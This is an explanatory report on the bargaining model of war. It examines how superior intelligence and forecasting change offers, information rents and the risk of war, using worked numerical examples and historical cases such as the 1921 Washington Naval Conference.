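# The bargaining model of war when one side has superior intelligence and forecasting

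## The bargaining model of war

The bargaining model of war is a theory in political science that treats war as a failed negotiation. Two states want the same thing, say a stretch of territory or influence over a neighbour. They can divide it by agreement or fight over it. Fighting kills people and costs money, so both would do better to agree on something close to the war's likely result. The model is an attempt to explain why states sometimes fight anyway.

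In most versions of the model, each state knows things about itself that the other does not. Satellites, intercepted messages and now AI systems could let one state know far more about the other's strength, willingness to fight and plans than the other knows about it. In this report, the informed state is the one with better intelligence and forecasting, and its rival is the other. It is not obvious whether this advantage makes war between them more or less likely.

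### Fearon's puzzle

The political scientist James Fearon gave the model its standard form in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). He reasoned that whatever settlement a war ends in, the two states could have agreed to it beforehand and avoided the losses from fighting. This holds even for a state that expects to gain more from the war than it loses, since it would gain still more from the same settlement without a war. An explanation of war between rational states therefore has to show what stopped them from finding a deal that both preferred, not just why fighting looked attractive. Fearon thought that several familiar explanations fail to show this. The absence of a world government, for instance, explains why states are free to attack each other, but not why they would choose such a destructive way to settle a dispute.

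A little arithmetic makes the point exact. Let the prize be worth 1, so that a settlement is a division of 1 into two shares. If war comes, the informed state wins with probability *p* and the winner takes everything. War costs the informed state *c* and the rival *k*, win or lose, in the same units as the prize. The values of going to war are then:

- for the informed state, *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 − *c* = *p* − *c*
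- for the rival, (1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × 0 − *k* = 1 − *p* − *k*

If *p* = 0.7 and each side's cost of war is 0.1, war is worth 0.6 to the informed state and 0.2 to the rival. These values are their reservation points, the worst settlements each would accept rather than fight. The rival will accept any deal that leaves it at least 0.2, so the informed state can get at most 0.8. Both sides therefore prefer any division that gives the informed state between 0.6 and 0.8 to war. The width of this bargaining range is (*p* + *k*) − (*p* − *c*) = *c* + *k*, the combined costs of war, which is 0.2 here.

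The width of the bargaining range does not depend on the probability of winning. If the informed state's chance rose to 0.9, the range would move to between 0.8 and 1 but stay just as wide. Lopsided power by itself leaves as much room for a deal as even power does, though it changes which side the deal favors. Fearon defines the costs of war relative to what a state has at stake, so a rival that cares intensely about the prize has a low *k* even if it expects to suffer badly. This is how resolve, the willingness to bear the costs and risks of fighting, enters the model. With *k* at 0.02 instead of 0.1, the rival would accept no less than 0.28.

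Fearon's argument depends on three assumptions. There must be some true probability of victory, even if the two states estimate it differently. Leaders must not enjoy gambling for its own sake (he allows that Hitler may have been an exception). And the states must be able to divide the prize finely enough for some division to fall within the bargaining range.

The bargaining model assumes that the prize can be divided, so war could occur when it cannot. In a primer for students, the political scientist Miller calls this the explanation of war that beginners grasp most readily and also the least useful one. Fearon accepts the logic but sets the explanation aside, because most disputes have many parts, and states can trade one part against another or pay each other. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and Mafia families have even used lotteries to share out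 construction contracts. The usual example of an indivisible prize is the Spanish throne, which set off the Franco-Prussian War of 1870. Two princes could not hold the throne at once, and nobody proposed that they reign in alternate years, but only custom and domestic politics ruled that out.

### Private information and commitment problems

Fearon accepts the two remaining explanations. One is that a state has private information about itself and a reason to misrepresent it. The information may concern its capabilities, meaning whatever determines the chance of winning, or its resolve. Ignorance alone would not be enough to explain war, because a state unsure of its opponent's reservation point could just ask.

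A rival that would settle for 0.2 does better if the informed state thinks it would fight rather than accept less than 0.3. It will therefore claim that it would fight whether or not this is true, and the informed state learns nothing from the claim. Fearon proved a version of this for his model. When statements do not themselves change either side's payoffs, and the state making the demand does not choose among demands at random, it makes the same demand whatever the other side announces. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning was accurate but changed little in Berlin. Three days earlier, the German secretary of state had written to his ambassador in London that some "blustering in St. Petersburg" was certain.

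To be believed, a state has to do something that a less resolute state would not dare to do, such as mobilising its army, but such actions make war more likely. They can also mislead. *Bargaining and War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2013), a survey of formal models, analyses a case first studied by Brito and Intriligator in 1985, in which a weak state sometimes arms itself to pass for a tough one. The opponent knows this, so it sometimes refuses an armed state's demands. If that state is in fact tough, the two fight.

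One of Fearon's cases is the war of 1904, before which Japan had what he calls a "far superior intelligence service". It gave Japanese generals a clear picture of Russian strengths and weaknesses in Northeast Asia. The Japanese also knew how much their own army had improved, which hardly anyone in Europe did. The Japanese chief of staff put the chance of victory at about even if Japan attacked at once. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, so they turned down repeated Japanese offers of compromise. Japan could not change their minds, because the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese claims about the quality of Japanese troops, and explaining how Japan meant to win would have spoiled the plan. The war came partly because Russia underestimated Japan, which suggests that having better intelligence does not ensure a peaceful settlement. The case does not isolate the effect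 of good intelligence, however, since part of what Japan knew was about itself.

The other explanation is the commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer to war fails because one of them would later gain by breaking it. Even complete honesty about the present would not solve this. Suppose striking first is a large advantage, so that the informed state wins with probability 0.85 if it attacks by surprise and 0.55 if the rival does. With costs still at 0.1, the informed state needs a share of at least 0.75 to have no reason to attack. The rival, which would win with probability 0.45 by striking first, needs at least 0.35. These shares add up to 1.10, but there is only 1 to divide. Both would still prefer a 70–30 split to a war in which neither surprised the other, but neither can trust the other to keep to it.

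Commitment problems also arise when power is shifting, or when the disputed territory would itself strengthen whoever gets it. In 1914 German leaders feared the growth of the Russian army. Russia might have promised restraint in the Balkans, but the promise would have had little credibility because a stronger Russia would have had good reason to press its advantage there. Fearon doubts that this fear alone would have caused the war, and thinks it more probably made German leaders more willing to run risks that private information had created. Powell (2006) observed in *War as a Commitment Problem* that most formal work on war had concentrated on information. The distinction matters for the informed state because better intelligence directly helps it learn what a rival is hiding, but it is much less clear that it makes either side's promises more credible.

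### The take-it-or-leave-it offer

A bargaining range contains many possible deals, so the model needs a rule for picking one. The simplest is the take-it-or-leave-it offer, in which one state proposes a division and the other accepts it or goes to war. If the informed state in the example makes the offer and knows the rival's reservation point exactly, it asks for 0.8. The rival accepts the remaining 0.2 because it would do no better by fighting. Together the two states save 0.2 by not fighting, and the informed state gets all of that saving.

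That success comes partly from making the offer and partly from knowing the rival. If the rival made the offer and were equally well informed, the informed state would end up with 0.6. Baliga and Sjöström's survey includes a related result, in which a rich country offers a poorer one a payment to keep the peace. The payment depends on what war would cost the poorer country, which decides whether to fight, and not on what it would cost the rich country. The useful intelligence is therefore about the cost of war to the side that accepts or rejects the offer.

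If the informed state loses that knowledge, it cannot tell whether the rival's cost of war is 0.1 or something lower. If it demands 0.8, a rival with the higher cost will accept, but one with a lower cost will fight. If it demands less, war is less likely, but a higher-cost rival gets more than it would have settled for. This extra share is called an information rent, and the rival gets it because the other state cannot tell how little it would accept. The state therefore faces a risk-return trade-off, in which better terms come with a higher chance of refusal. Fearon showed that, under fairly general conditions, a state whose own costs of war are low enough will always choose a demand that carries some risk of war. Such a war results from a risk the state took knowingly, in the hope of better terms. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes the same trade-off among AI agents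 that bargain with one another, and traces both failed sales and avoidable conflicts to it.

### What "superior intelligence" can mean

So far, the informed state's advantage has been knowing a single number, the rival's reservation point. Real intelligence services work with more complicated information, and "superior intelligence" may mean seeing a rival's forces, knowing its intentions, or forecasting choices it has not yet made.

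Practitioners have long made a similar distinction. In a March 1996 speech, Gannon, then the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, separated "secrets" from "mysteries". The specifications of a foreign weapon are a secret, which a spy can steal. Whether Boris Yeltsin would have another heart attack before the Russian election that June was a mystery, because there was not yet an answer to steal. Gregory Treverton, once vice chairman of the US National Intelligence Council, made much the same distinction in *Risks and Riddles*, an essay for Smithsonian magazine. The number of Soviet missiles was a puzzle, which had an answer even when nobody in Washington knew it. The answer to a mystery depends on how a range of factors will interact in the future. A leader's intentions are a secret if he has already made his decision and a mystery, perhaps even to him, if he has not.

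The months before Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 show all of this. According to The Intercept (2022), which spoke to current and former US intelligence officials, American agencies easily followed the Russian build-up from the spring of 2021, and Russia did little to conceal it. Vladimir Putin's intentions were harder to judge. In December and again in January, the CIA reported that he had not yet committed to invading. The agencies became convinced that he would invade only in February. On 18 February President Biden warned publicly that the attack would come within the week, and it came on the 24th. Dylan and Maguire (2022) also contrast columns of armour, which are hard to hide, with Putin's plans, which were far harder to estimate.

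The officials would not describe their evidence for when Putin made his decision, and he may have made it earlier than they thought. If they were right, though, no intercept in December could have revealed the decision, because he had not yet made it. Analysts could still forecast it, and some at the Pentagon did so from the forces themselves, arguing that the deployment was too large and expensive for a bluff. Similarly, the Asan Forum's *Deciphering China's Intentions* suggests that China has probably not set precise goals for dates beyond the Communist Party's current five-year plan, so even senior officials may have no answer to questions about its longer-range intentions.

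Different kinds of knowledge inform different parts of the model. A count of tanks and missiles improves the estimate of *p*. Knowledge of what a government wants, and what it would suffer to get it, improves the estimate of *k*. Forecasting helps a state judge whether its rival will refuse a given demand next week or keep a given promise next year. A state can be strong in one of these and poor in the others. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, stresses that forecasting is also limited because opponents in war learn to make themselves unpredictable, so even a perfect intelligence would lose a good part of the time.

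### Two opposed predictions

One prediction is that superior intelligence brings peaceful settlements that favour the informed state. If that state knows its rival will accept 0.2, it can demand 0.8 without risking war. The rival accepts and loses only its information rent. Wars caused by hidden strength or resolve should become rare. Baliga and Sjöström's survey gives this prediction some theoretical support, since in the models it reviews, rational states that have complete information and can pay each other freely always reach a settlement. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps makes the related argument that faster development of artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, could make relations between the great powers more stable.

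But complete information in those models means that both sides have it. The opposite prediction is based on what the rival does not know. The rival may not know how much the informed state knows, so it may take an accurate demand for a bluff. It also cannot see the informed state's intentions. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adapts Fearon's signalling games to a state that is about to gain a decisive advantage through AI. That state knows whether it would use the advantage to violate the other's sovereignty, but the other state does not, and its fear that this would happen can lead to a preventive war. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney thinks that both of Fearon's mechanisms, especially commitment problems, create a significant risk of a pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligent AI.

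Information can even hurt the side that receives it. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) proves that in some games between an attacker and a defender, an informed AI acting in the defender's interest leaves the defender worse off on average than no AI at all. A binding promise by the AI to reveal nothing would undo the damage. Without one, nobody can count on its silence, because once the AI knows the facts it has a reason to disclose them. On this second prediction, superior intelligence makes bargaining more dangerous because the rival hides, limits its own options or strikes early, and the informed state ends up fighting over terms it had good reason to think the rival would accept.

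## Offers made by a state that knows its rival's lowest acceptable deal

The prediction of peaceful settlement is easiest to examine when the informed state is unsure only of the rival's cost of war. The informed state's chance of winning is still 0.7 and its own cost is 0.1, so war is worth 0.6 to it. The rival knows its own cost, *k*, but the informed state knows only that *k* is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 0.3. War is worth 0.3 − *k* to the rival, so its reservation point lies between 0 (when *k* is 0.3) and 0.3 (when *k* is 0). The informed state makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer.

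### The best offer without intelligence

Suppose the informed state's agencies have not yet learned anything about *k*, and it offers the rival a share *x*. The rival accepts if *x* is at least 0.3 − *k*, which happens with probability *x*/0.3. The informed state then keeps 1 − *x*. If the rival refuses, it fights and gets 0.6. Its expected payoff is:

(*x*/0.3)(1 − *x*) + (1 − *x*/0.3)(0.6) = 0.6 + *x*(0.4 − *x*)/0.3

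The informed state's expected payoff is largest at *x* = 0.2, where it is 0.733. Two rivals in three accept this offer, and those with a cost below 0.1 fight. The rival's expected payoff is 0.217, because it receives 0.2 two times in three and otherwise fights a war worth 0.25 to it on average. The two payoffs add up to 0.95 rather than 1 because there is a one-third chance of a war that costs the two sides an average of 0.15 between them, an expected loss of 0.05.

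The informed state could avoid war altogether by offering 0.3, but it would then get only 0.7. Compared with offering 0.2, this avoids war with one rival in three, which is worth 0.033 on average, but gives an extra 0.1 to the two in three that would have accepted 0.2. Powell and others treat this risk-return trade-off as the typical result of private information.

### What exact knowledge is worth

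If the informed state learns *k* exactly, it offers 0.3 − *k*, or slightly more to ensure that the rival prefers the deal. Every rival accepts, so there is no war, and the average payoffs become 0.85 for the informed state and 0.15 for the rival. The informed state gains 0.117. Of this, 0.05 is the saved cost of war and 0.067 is the information rent the rival used to collect, so more than half of the gain comes at the rival's expense.

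No rival does better than before, including those that now avoid a war. A rival with a war cost of 0.05 used to refuse the offer of 0.2 and fight a war worth 0.25 to it, and now it receives a settlement worth the same 0.25. A rival with a cost of 0.3 loses the most, because its settlement falls from 0.2 to 0.

Knowing the rival's lowest acceptable deal prevents more wars when war would cost the informed state little, because without that knowledge such a state would risk a low offer. If war would cost it nothing, its best offer without the knowledge would be 0.15, and half of all rivals would fight. If war would cost it 0.3 or more, it would offer 0.3 even without the knowledge, and no rival would fight. The knowledge would then bring it 0.15 in rent but prevent no wars.

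### A margin of error that the informed state knows about

No agency knows a foreign government's reservation point exactly. Suppose the informed state estimates its rival's reservation point at 0.15 and knows that the estimate could be off by up to 0.02, so the true value lies between 0.13 and 0.17. It can offer 0.17, which a rival anywhere in that range will accept, and keep 0.83. If it offered 0.16 instead, it would keep an extra 0.01 three times in four and go to war the fourth time, and its expected payoff would fall to 0.78. The informed state loses much less by raising its offer slightly than by risking refusal, so the small error does not lead to war.

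If all values within the margin of error are equally likely, the informed state pads its offer by the full margin only if that margin is at most a third of the bargaining range it expects. For the rival above, the expected range is 0.25 wide, so margins up to 0.083 produce no war. With a margin of 0.1, the best offer is 0.225, and the chance of war is one in eight. Tougher rivals leave a narrower range, so the largest margin that produces no war is smaller. It falls to 0.033 for a rival whose reservation point is estimated at 0.3.

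Real errors also have no fixed maximum size. If they follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02, the informed state adds about 0.035 to its offer and accepts a 4% chance of war, because covering the rarest errors would mean conceding more than the lower risk is worth. A standard deviation of 0.01 brings the chance below 2%. The argument holds only for errors the informed state suspects, since it will not raise its offer to cover any others.

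### Price discrimination and partial intelligence

A state that knows its rival's lowest acceptable deal closely resembles a monopolist that knows the most each customer would pay. Under perfect price discrimination, the monopolist charges each customer exactly that amount, so it loses no sales and its customers gain nothing from buying. A settlement corresponds to a sale, a war to a lost sale, and the information rent to the amount a customer saves when the price is below what they would have paid.

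The parallel with price discrimination is most useful when intelligence is good but incomplete. In *The Limits of Price Discrimination*, Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2015) found that extra information about customers can lead to any division of the gains from trade that meets three conditions. Customers must do at least as well as if they bought nothing, the seller must earn at least what it would by charging everyone one price, and the total cannot exceed what efficient trade would yield. Which division occurs depends on exactly what the seller learns.

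In the running example, this means partial intelligence could leave the rival with anything from 0.15 to 0.267 on average. The upper figure is more than the 0.217 the rival gets when the other state has no intelligence. Suppose an agency can tell only whether the rival's cost is above or below 0.1. The informed state's best offer is then 0.3 to a low-cost rival and 0.2 to a high-cost one. Either type of rival accepts, and both states are better off on average than they would be without the intelligence.

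| What the informed state knows about *k* | Chance of war | Informed state's payoff | Rival's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and 0.3 | 1 in 3 | 0.733 | 0.217 |
| Above or below 0.1 | 0 | 0.767 | 0.233 |
| Within 0.02 | 0 | about 0.83 | about 0.17 |
| Exactly | 0 | 0.85 | 0.15 |

In this example, knowing one crude fact is enough for the informed state to prevent every war. Knowing more only lets it gain money at its rival's expense.

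But the result of Bergemann and colleagues also allows intelligence to make war more likely. Suppose the informed state now has different beliefs, with an 80% chance that the rival is tough (its cost is 0) and a 20% chance that it is weak (its cost is 0.3). If the informed state offers 0.3, both types accept and it keeps 0.7. If it offers nothing, a weak rival gives in and a tough one fights, for an average payoff of 0.68. It therefore offers 0.3, and there is no war. Then an intelligence agency starts to flag weak rivals. It catches all of them, but also flags a quarter of the tough ones by mistake. A flagged rival is now equally likely to be weak or tough, so offering it nothing yields 0.8 on average. The informed state does so, and half of the flagged rivals fight. The chance of war rises from zero to one in five, even though the informed state knows exactly how unreliable the flag is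 and is right to act on it, since its average payoff rises from 0.7 to 0.74.

An improvement in intelligence does not always lower the risk of war. Even crude information can make a state more cautious if it would otherwise have risked an offer its rival might reject, but it can also lead a state that would have been cautious to take that risk. The danger reliably goes away only when the state knows its rival's lowest acceptable deal almost exactly.

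### Buying arms or buying intelligence

A state that wants better terms can also try to become stronger. In *Arms, Intelligence, and War* (2012), Philip Arena and Scott Wolford modelled states that choose between spending on arms and on intelligence. In the running example, if arms raise the informed state's chance of winning by 0.1 and it still knows nothing about *k*, it cuts its offer from 0.2 to 0.1 and its expected payoff rises by 0.1. The same rivals refuse as before, so the chance of war stays at one in three.

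Knowing *k* exactly is worth as much to this state as buying enough arms to raise its chance of winning from 0.7 to about 0.82, so it will buy whichever is cheaper. Intelligence removes the risk of war, while arms leave it unchanged, but this difference doesn't affect the state's choice even though it matters to everyone else. The two are also partial substitutes. Once the state knows *k* exactly, adding another 0.1 to its chance of winning raises its expected payoff by only 0.083, because some high-cost rivals already concede the whole prize.

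### Who makes the offer, and whether it is final

All of these gains depend on the informed state making the offer. When an equally well-informed rival makes it, the informed state gets 0.6 whether or not it knows *k*. If each side is equally likely to make the offer, knowledge is worth 0.058, half as much as before. A state with excellent intelligence but little control over who makes the offer may therefore gain less from its knowledge than in the basic example.

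The example also assumes that a refusal means war, but in most diplomacy it leads to more talks. Even then, a state can't make up for a lack of intelligence by starting low and raising its offer until the rival accepts. A rival that expects this will refuse the low offers, however much it dreads war. The economist Ronald Coase made the same argument about a monopolist that can keep cutting its prices. Patient customers wait, so the monopolist ends up charging close to its lowest price from the start. If offers follow one another quickly, the uninformed state likewise soon offers about 0.3. There is little war, and the state gets about 0.7. Exact knowledge would be worth 0.15 to it, more than in the take-it-or-leave-it case, and all of that would be rent. When talks are quick and easy, intelligence mostly gets a state better terms.

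An informed state has no reason to raise an offer that already equals the lowest deal its rival will accept. A rival that understands this gains nothing by waiting. If the rival does not realise how much the informed state knows, it may hold out for a better offer and not get one. However, a rival that can commit itself to refusing the lowest offer may get a better one.

A more serious objection is that a rival may reject a low offer out of pride. In laboratory versions of the take-it-or-leave-it offer, people often reject shares below about a fifth, even though refusing leaves both players with nothing. Governments answer to publics that may feel the same way. If the rival would give up 0.05 to avoid humiliation, its reservation point rises by 0.05. An informed state that knows this offers the extra 0.05 and still avoids war, as long as the increase doesn't use up the whole bargaining range.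 A rival that insisted on a little over a quarter of the joint gain from avoiding war would do as well against a fully informed state as against an uninformed one.

It is much harder to allow for resentment caused by the minimal offer itself. A rival may accept an offer of 0.15 from a state that seems to be guessing, but find the same offer intolerable from one that has plainly read its cabinet papers and offered the bare minimum. The informed state may then do better to offer more than that minimum.

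### The Washington Naval Conference

In November 1921 the United States, Britain, Japan and other powers met in Washington to limit their fleets. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened with a plan to stop building battleships for ten years and scrap dozens of them, which would leave the American, British and Japanese navies in a ratio of 10:10:6. Japan wanted 10:7 against the United States. According to *Issues in British and American Signals Intelligence, 1919-1932* (Ferris 2015), naval officers on both sides thought the difference might decide whether Japan could hold off the American navy in a war.

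Meanwhile, Herbert Yardley's codebreaking bureau in New York, funded jointly by the State Department and the army, was reading Japan's diplomatic telegrams. According to one U.S. Army account, its output was nearly 5,000 messages in a few months. *Signals Intelligence and the Washington Naval Conference* (Markle 1985) describes the most important one, a telegram of 28 November with Tokyo's fallback positions. Tokyo told its delegates to avoid a clash and press for 10:7. If that failed, they could accept 10:6.5. Their next fallback was 10:6, provided that Japan could keep its new battleship *Mutsu* and the powers froze or reduced their fortifications in the Pacific. Tokyo hoped to avoid Hughes's plain 10:6 if possible, which suggests that it would have accepted even that.

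About two weeks later, Japan gave up its demand for a 10:7 ratio. Yardley claimed much of the credit. According to American Heritage, he compared the talks to stud poker in which one player knows the other's hidden card. Official and professional histories have mostly agreed with him. An NSA history credits his bureau when it describes how the United States "out-negotiated" Japan. Nedved (2023) calls the conference the bureau's most celebrated achievement, and adds that the bureau also discovered that Japan was willing to make concessions over Yap, a Pacific island where undersea cables met.

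The dates make it doubtful that the decrypts had a large effect on the ratio. Hughes had announced 10:6 before Japan's delegation had worked out a position, let alone telegraphed one. On 27 November, the day before Tokyo sent its fallback positions, he told the American ambassador in Tokyo that he would stand by his original proposal. The ambassador had already reported that the Japanese government badly wanted an agreement and would not support its chief delegate, Baron Katō, in an extreme position. Markle concludes that the decrypts confirmed American policy and did not change it. Ferris thinks that 10:6 "might have emerged anyway", since Britain wanted it too, and points out that the New York Times had guessed Japan's limit without the decrypts.

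The decrypts were still useful as confirmation. On 2 December Katō told Hughes that the demand for 10:7 came from Tokyo and had the government's full support. The decrypts and the ambassador's reports gave Hughes good reason to think that the delegation had originated the demand and that Tokyo was ready to retreat. A less certain negotiator might have offered 10:6.5 to be safe. In the model's terms, the decrypts may have spared Hughes an unnecessary concession, although nobody can know whether he would have made one.

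Japanese telegrams also helped Hughes with smaller matters. In the summer of 1921, Britain proposed a preliminary meeting in London. The telegrams showed that Tokyo did not much care about the meeting and was not working with London against the United States, which made it easier for Hughes to refuse. In January 1922, when the powers were arguing over which islands the freeze on fortifications would cover, at least ten telegrams urged Tokyo to give way. Markle thinks these may have encouraged Hughes to hold firm. Japan eventually agreed to include Okinawa, though it got the Aleutian Islands included in return.

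The model fits the final terms less well, because the United States did not hold Japan to its reservation point. Japan kept the *Mutsu* and got the freeze, which was its third position rather than its fourth. The freeze covered Guam and the Philippines, where Hughes knew that Congress would not pay for major bases, so he gave up little by agreeing to it, but it was worth a great deal to Japan. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* argues that it gave Japan naval dominance in the western Pacific. When a dispute has several parts, an informed state can identify concessions that matter little to it and a lot to its rival. A model with a single prize to divide leaves out this use of intelligence.

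Japan had its own reasons to accept. Katō warned Tokyo on 1 December that if the conference failed, a naval race would leave Japan with less than the 60% it was refusing. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* notes that he also saw an advantage in limits that would shrink the American fleet. Ferris judges that Japan did better in naval terms than either of the other two powers. He thinks that what the Americans knew would have supported a much tougher stance than 10:6, but they did not take one.

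The alternative to agreement in Washington was a costly arms race, not a war. The conference is therefore better evidence about how intelligence affects the terms of a deal than about whether it keeps the peace. It also shows that the same state can make the offer and know its rival's limits. Hughes drew up his plan at home, so there were no telegrams about it for British codebreakers to read. The plan surprised the Japanese delegates, who then had to consult Tokyo by cable, producing the messages that Yardley's bureau was waiting for.

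At the London Naval Conference of 1930, Britain had the codebreaking advantage and read every delegation's telegrams. The British negotiator Robert Craigie used them to suggest a compromise on heavy cruisers that both Japan and the United States could accept, without the Americans suspecting his role. The decrypts also showed how strongly the Japanese navy opposed a deal, which made Britain more willing to compromise. A rival that turns out to be tough also gets a better offer in the running example. When Britain and the United States instead put pressure on the government in Tokyo, the chief Japanese delegate complained that this would "savour of coercion" and had hardened his naval colleagues.

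The greatest harm came after the bargaining ended. Yardley lost his job when the State Department withdrew its support for the bureau, and in 1931 he published a book about its work. Japanese critics blamed Kijūrō Shidehara, who had been ambassador in Washington during the conference and was now foreign minister, for failing to protect Japan's telegrams. Ferris argues that the revelation, together with news of the pressure on Tokyo in 1930, discredited both naval treaties and the Japanese liberals who had made them, and helped push Japan towards the Pacific War. Powerful figures in the Japanese navy already opposed the treaties before they knew of Yardley, so his book can have been only part of the reason.

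## Hidden resolve and hidden military strength

So far, the informed state has been unsure only of its rival's costs of war. The rival may also hide how well it would fight, which affects the bargaining differently.

### Private values and common values

A state's hidden cost of war affects only how much that state values fighting. If the rival's cost is 0.05 rather than 0.25, war is worth 0.2 more to the rival. The informed state still wins with probability 0.7, has a war cost of 0.1 and values war at 0.6. Economists call this a case of private values.

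Hidden military strength affects what war is worth to both sides. If the rival's army is better than anyone realised, so that its chance of winning is 0.45 rather than 0.3, war is worth 0.15 more to the rival and 0.15 less to the informed state. This is called common values, or interdependent values. When the rival's strength is hidden and it refuses an offer, the informed state should lower its estimate of its own chance of winning. A refusal gives it no reason to do so when only the rival's cost of fighting is hidden.

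### When peace can be guaranteed

Results about bargaining and war often depend on details such as who makes the first offer or whether a refusal ends the talks. In *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, Fey and Ramsay (2011) looked for results that hold regardless of such details. They used the revelation principle, the theorem that any equilibrium outcome of a bargaining procedure can also be reached by a simpler one, in which each state reports its private information to a go-between and has no reason to lie. If no procedure of this simpler kind can guarantee peace, no procedure can. Their one substantial condition is that agreements are voluntary, so either state can always fight instead of accepting.

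When only costs are hidden, there is always a procedure that guarantees peace. In the running example, a mediator could propose giving 70 percent to the informed state and 30 percent to the rival, whatever the two sides said. War is worth at most 0.6 to the informed state and 0.3 to the rival, so both accept. But the terms must be the same however resolute the rival is. If claiming to be resolute earned better terms and carried no risk of war, every rival would claim it. Fey and Ramsay prove that a more resolute state can expect to do better than a less resolute one only under procedures that sometimes end in war. Good intelligence can avoid this problem, because a state that already knows its rival's resolve can adjust the terms without relying on the rival's word.

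When strength is hidden and costs are known, some bargaining procedure can guarantee peace if, and only if, the two states' combined costs of war reach a threshold. The threshold depends on the strongest version of each state that the other considers possible. These two versions' expected chances of winning add up to more than 1, and the threshold is the amount above 1.

Suppose the rival's cost is known to be 0.15, but its chance of winning could be anything from 0.15 to 0.45. The informed state's own strength is also known, so it expects to win with probability 0.7 on average. The strongest rival wins with probability 0.45, so the threshold is 0.15. Combined costs are 0.25, which exceeds the threshold, so any fixed settlement that gives the rival between 0.3 and 0.4 achieves peace. But if war cost each side only 0.05, the strongest rival would insist on 0.40 and the informed state on 0.65,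 which is 0.05 more than there is to divide. Offering less to weaker rivals would not help, because they would pose as strong ones. Fey and Ramsay note that a third party, such as a great power, could keep the peace by supplying the missing 0.05.

*Domestic Constraints in Crisis Bargaining* (Liu, 2021) extends this to states whose leaders and citizens bear different costs of war. The prize must then be large enough to satisfy both groups in the strongest version of each state, in proportion to their political weight. This condition is harder to meet when a leader would suffer little from a war.

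### The best offer under each kind of uncertainty

Fey and Ramsay's theorems concern what the best possible procedure could achieve. A state that can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer has no reason to choose that procedure. Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa (2026), in *Learning When to Fight*, derive the offer it would make to a rival that knows its own strength:

offer = *m* + (*C* − *D*/2) / (2 − *λ*)

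Here *m* is the rival's average value of war, *C* is the average combined cost, and *D* is the difference between the rival's highest and lowest possible values of war. All values in that range are equally likely. *λ* is 0 if the hidden factor is purely resolve and 1 if it is purely strength. The offer never needs to exceed the rival's highest possible value of war.

In the running example, *m* is 0.15, *C* is 0.25 and *D* is 0.3. If resolve is hidden, the best offer is 0.2 and one rival in three refuses it, as before. If strength is hidden, the best offer is 0.25 and only one in six refuses.

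The difference arises because a slightly higher offer avoids war with the rival that was on the verge of refusing, and that rival's cost of war depends on what is hidden. When strength is hidden, all rivals have the same cost of war, so each war avoided saves 0.25. When resolve is hidden, the rival on the verge of refusing 0.2 has a cost of only 0.1, so avoiding war with it saves 0.2 and the informed state has less reason to raise its offer.

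Fey and Ramsay's results, in which hidden strength is the greater obstacle to peace, seem to point the other way, but they are compatible with this finding because they address a different question. In both versions of the example, a mediator could guarantee peace while leaving the informed state with as much as 0.7, but the state prefers to risk war because it expects more from its own offer. It expects 0.733 when resolve is hidden and only 0.704 when strength is hidden, so in the second case it accepts a one-in-six risk of war to gain 0.004.

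The order reverses once the spread exceeds twice the combined costs. If the average cost of war is 0.05 for each side and the spread is still 0.3, hidden strength leads to war 67% of the time and hidden resolve 58%. This reversal matters less than it seems to, because whenever hidden resolve varies that much, some rivals gain more from the fighting itself than the war costs the informed state, and no deal could satisfy both sides. In this example, the rival's hidden cost runs from −0.10 to 0.20, so some rivals gain up to 0.10 from fighting, while the war costs the informed state 0.05. If war is costly for every possible rival, hidden resolve is always at least as dangerous as hidden strength in this model.

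### Which kind intelligence can reveal

Forces are easier to observe than intentions, as the Russian build-up before 2022 showed, and military practice reflects the difference. *Notes on Intelligence Estimates*, an article published by the CIA, says the intelligence officer's job is to tell the commander what the enemy could do, and to add how likely the enemy is to do it only where the information allows. Fey and Ramsay point out that in the 1930s the British Foreign Office was relatively well informed about German armaments but unsure how far Hitler would go.

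The historical record is mixed on whether intentions are harder to judge than capabilities. Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, agrees that before the Second World War governments judged each other's intentions even worse than their capabilities. But he also reports the historian Ernest May's view that before the First World War they judged intentions better. Part of the reason may be that military strength depends on more than the size of the forces. Few people expected Germany's armoured offensive to defeat France in 1940, although both armies could be counted. Before the 1973 war, Egypt and Syria had little doubt that Israel would defend itself, but they did not know how well its army would cope with a surprise attack on two fronts. Jervis concludes that only war can settle the true military balance, and he thinks intentions may be impossible to determine even afterwards, with every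 record open.

### A secret weapon

Intelligence is most useful against a secret weapon, because the weapon already exists and can be found. Suppose the informed state discovers one that raises its rival's chance of winning from 0.3 to 0.45. If the rival's cost of war is 0.15, the informed state raises its offer from 0.15 to 0.3 and avoids a war that the lower offer would have unintentionally caused. The rival gets credit for its weapon without having to reveal it, which Japan could not achieve in 1904.

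Even a weapon's owner may not know how it will perform in battle. A prince who stole the design of a cannon in 1420 would still not have known which walls it could bring down. Gibilisco and colleagues cite research by Tchaouchev on the spread of cannon in the fifteenth century. Early uncertainty about how well cannon worked fuelled conflict, and later demonstrations on the battlefield reduced it by bringing states' beliefs into line.

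The Soviet missiles in Cuba show how misjudging an opponent's resolve can lead to misjudging its military strength. A steep rise in Soviet arms deliveries to the island prompted American intelligence to issue a special estimate on 19 September 1962, which judged that Moscow was unlikely to send strategic offensive weapons (Smith, *The Perils of Analysis*, 2007). Less than a month later, a spy plane photographed the missile sites. The analysts had mainly misjudged how much risk the Soviet leader would take, and no photograph could have corrected that in advance. Sherman Kent, who headed the board that wrote the estimate, examined the error in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964).

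### A leader who has not decided

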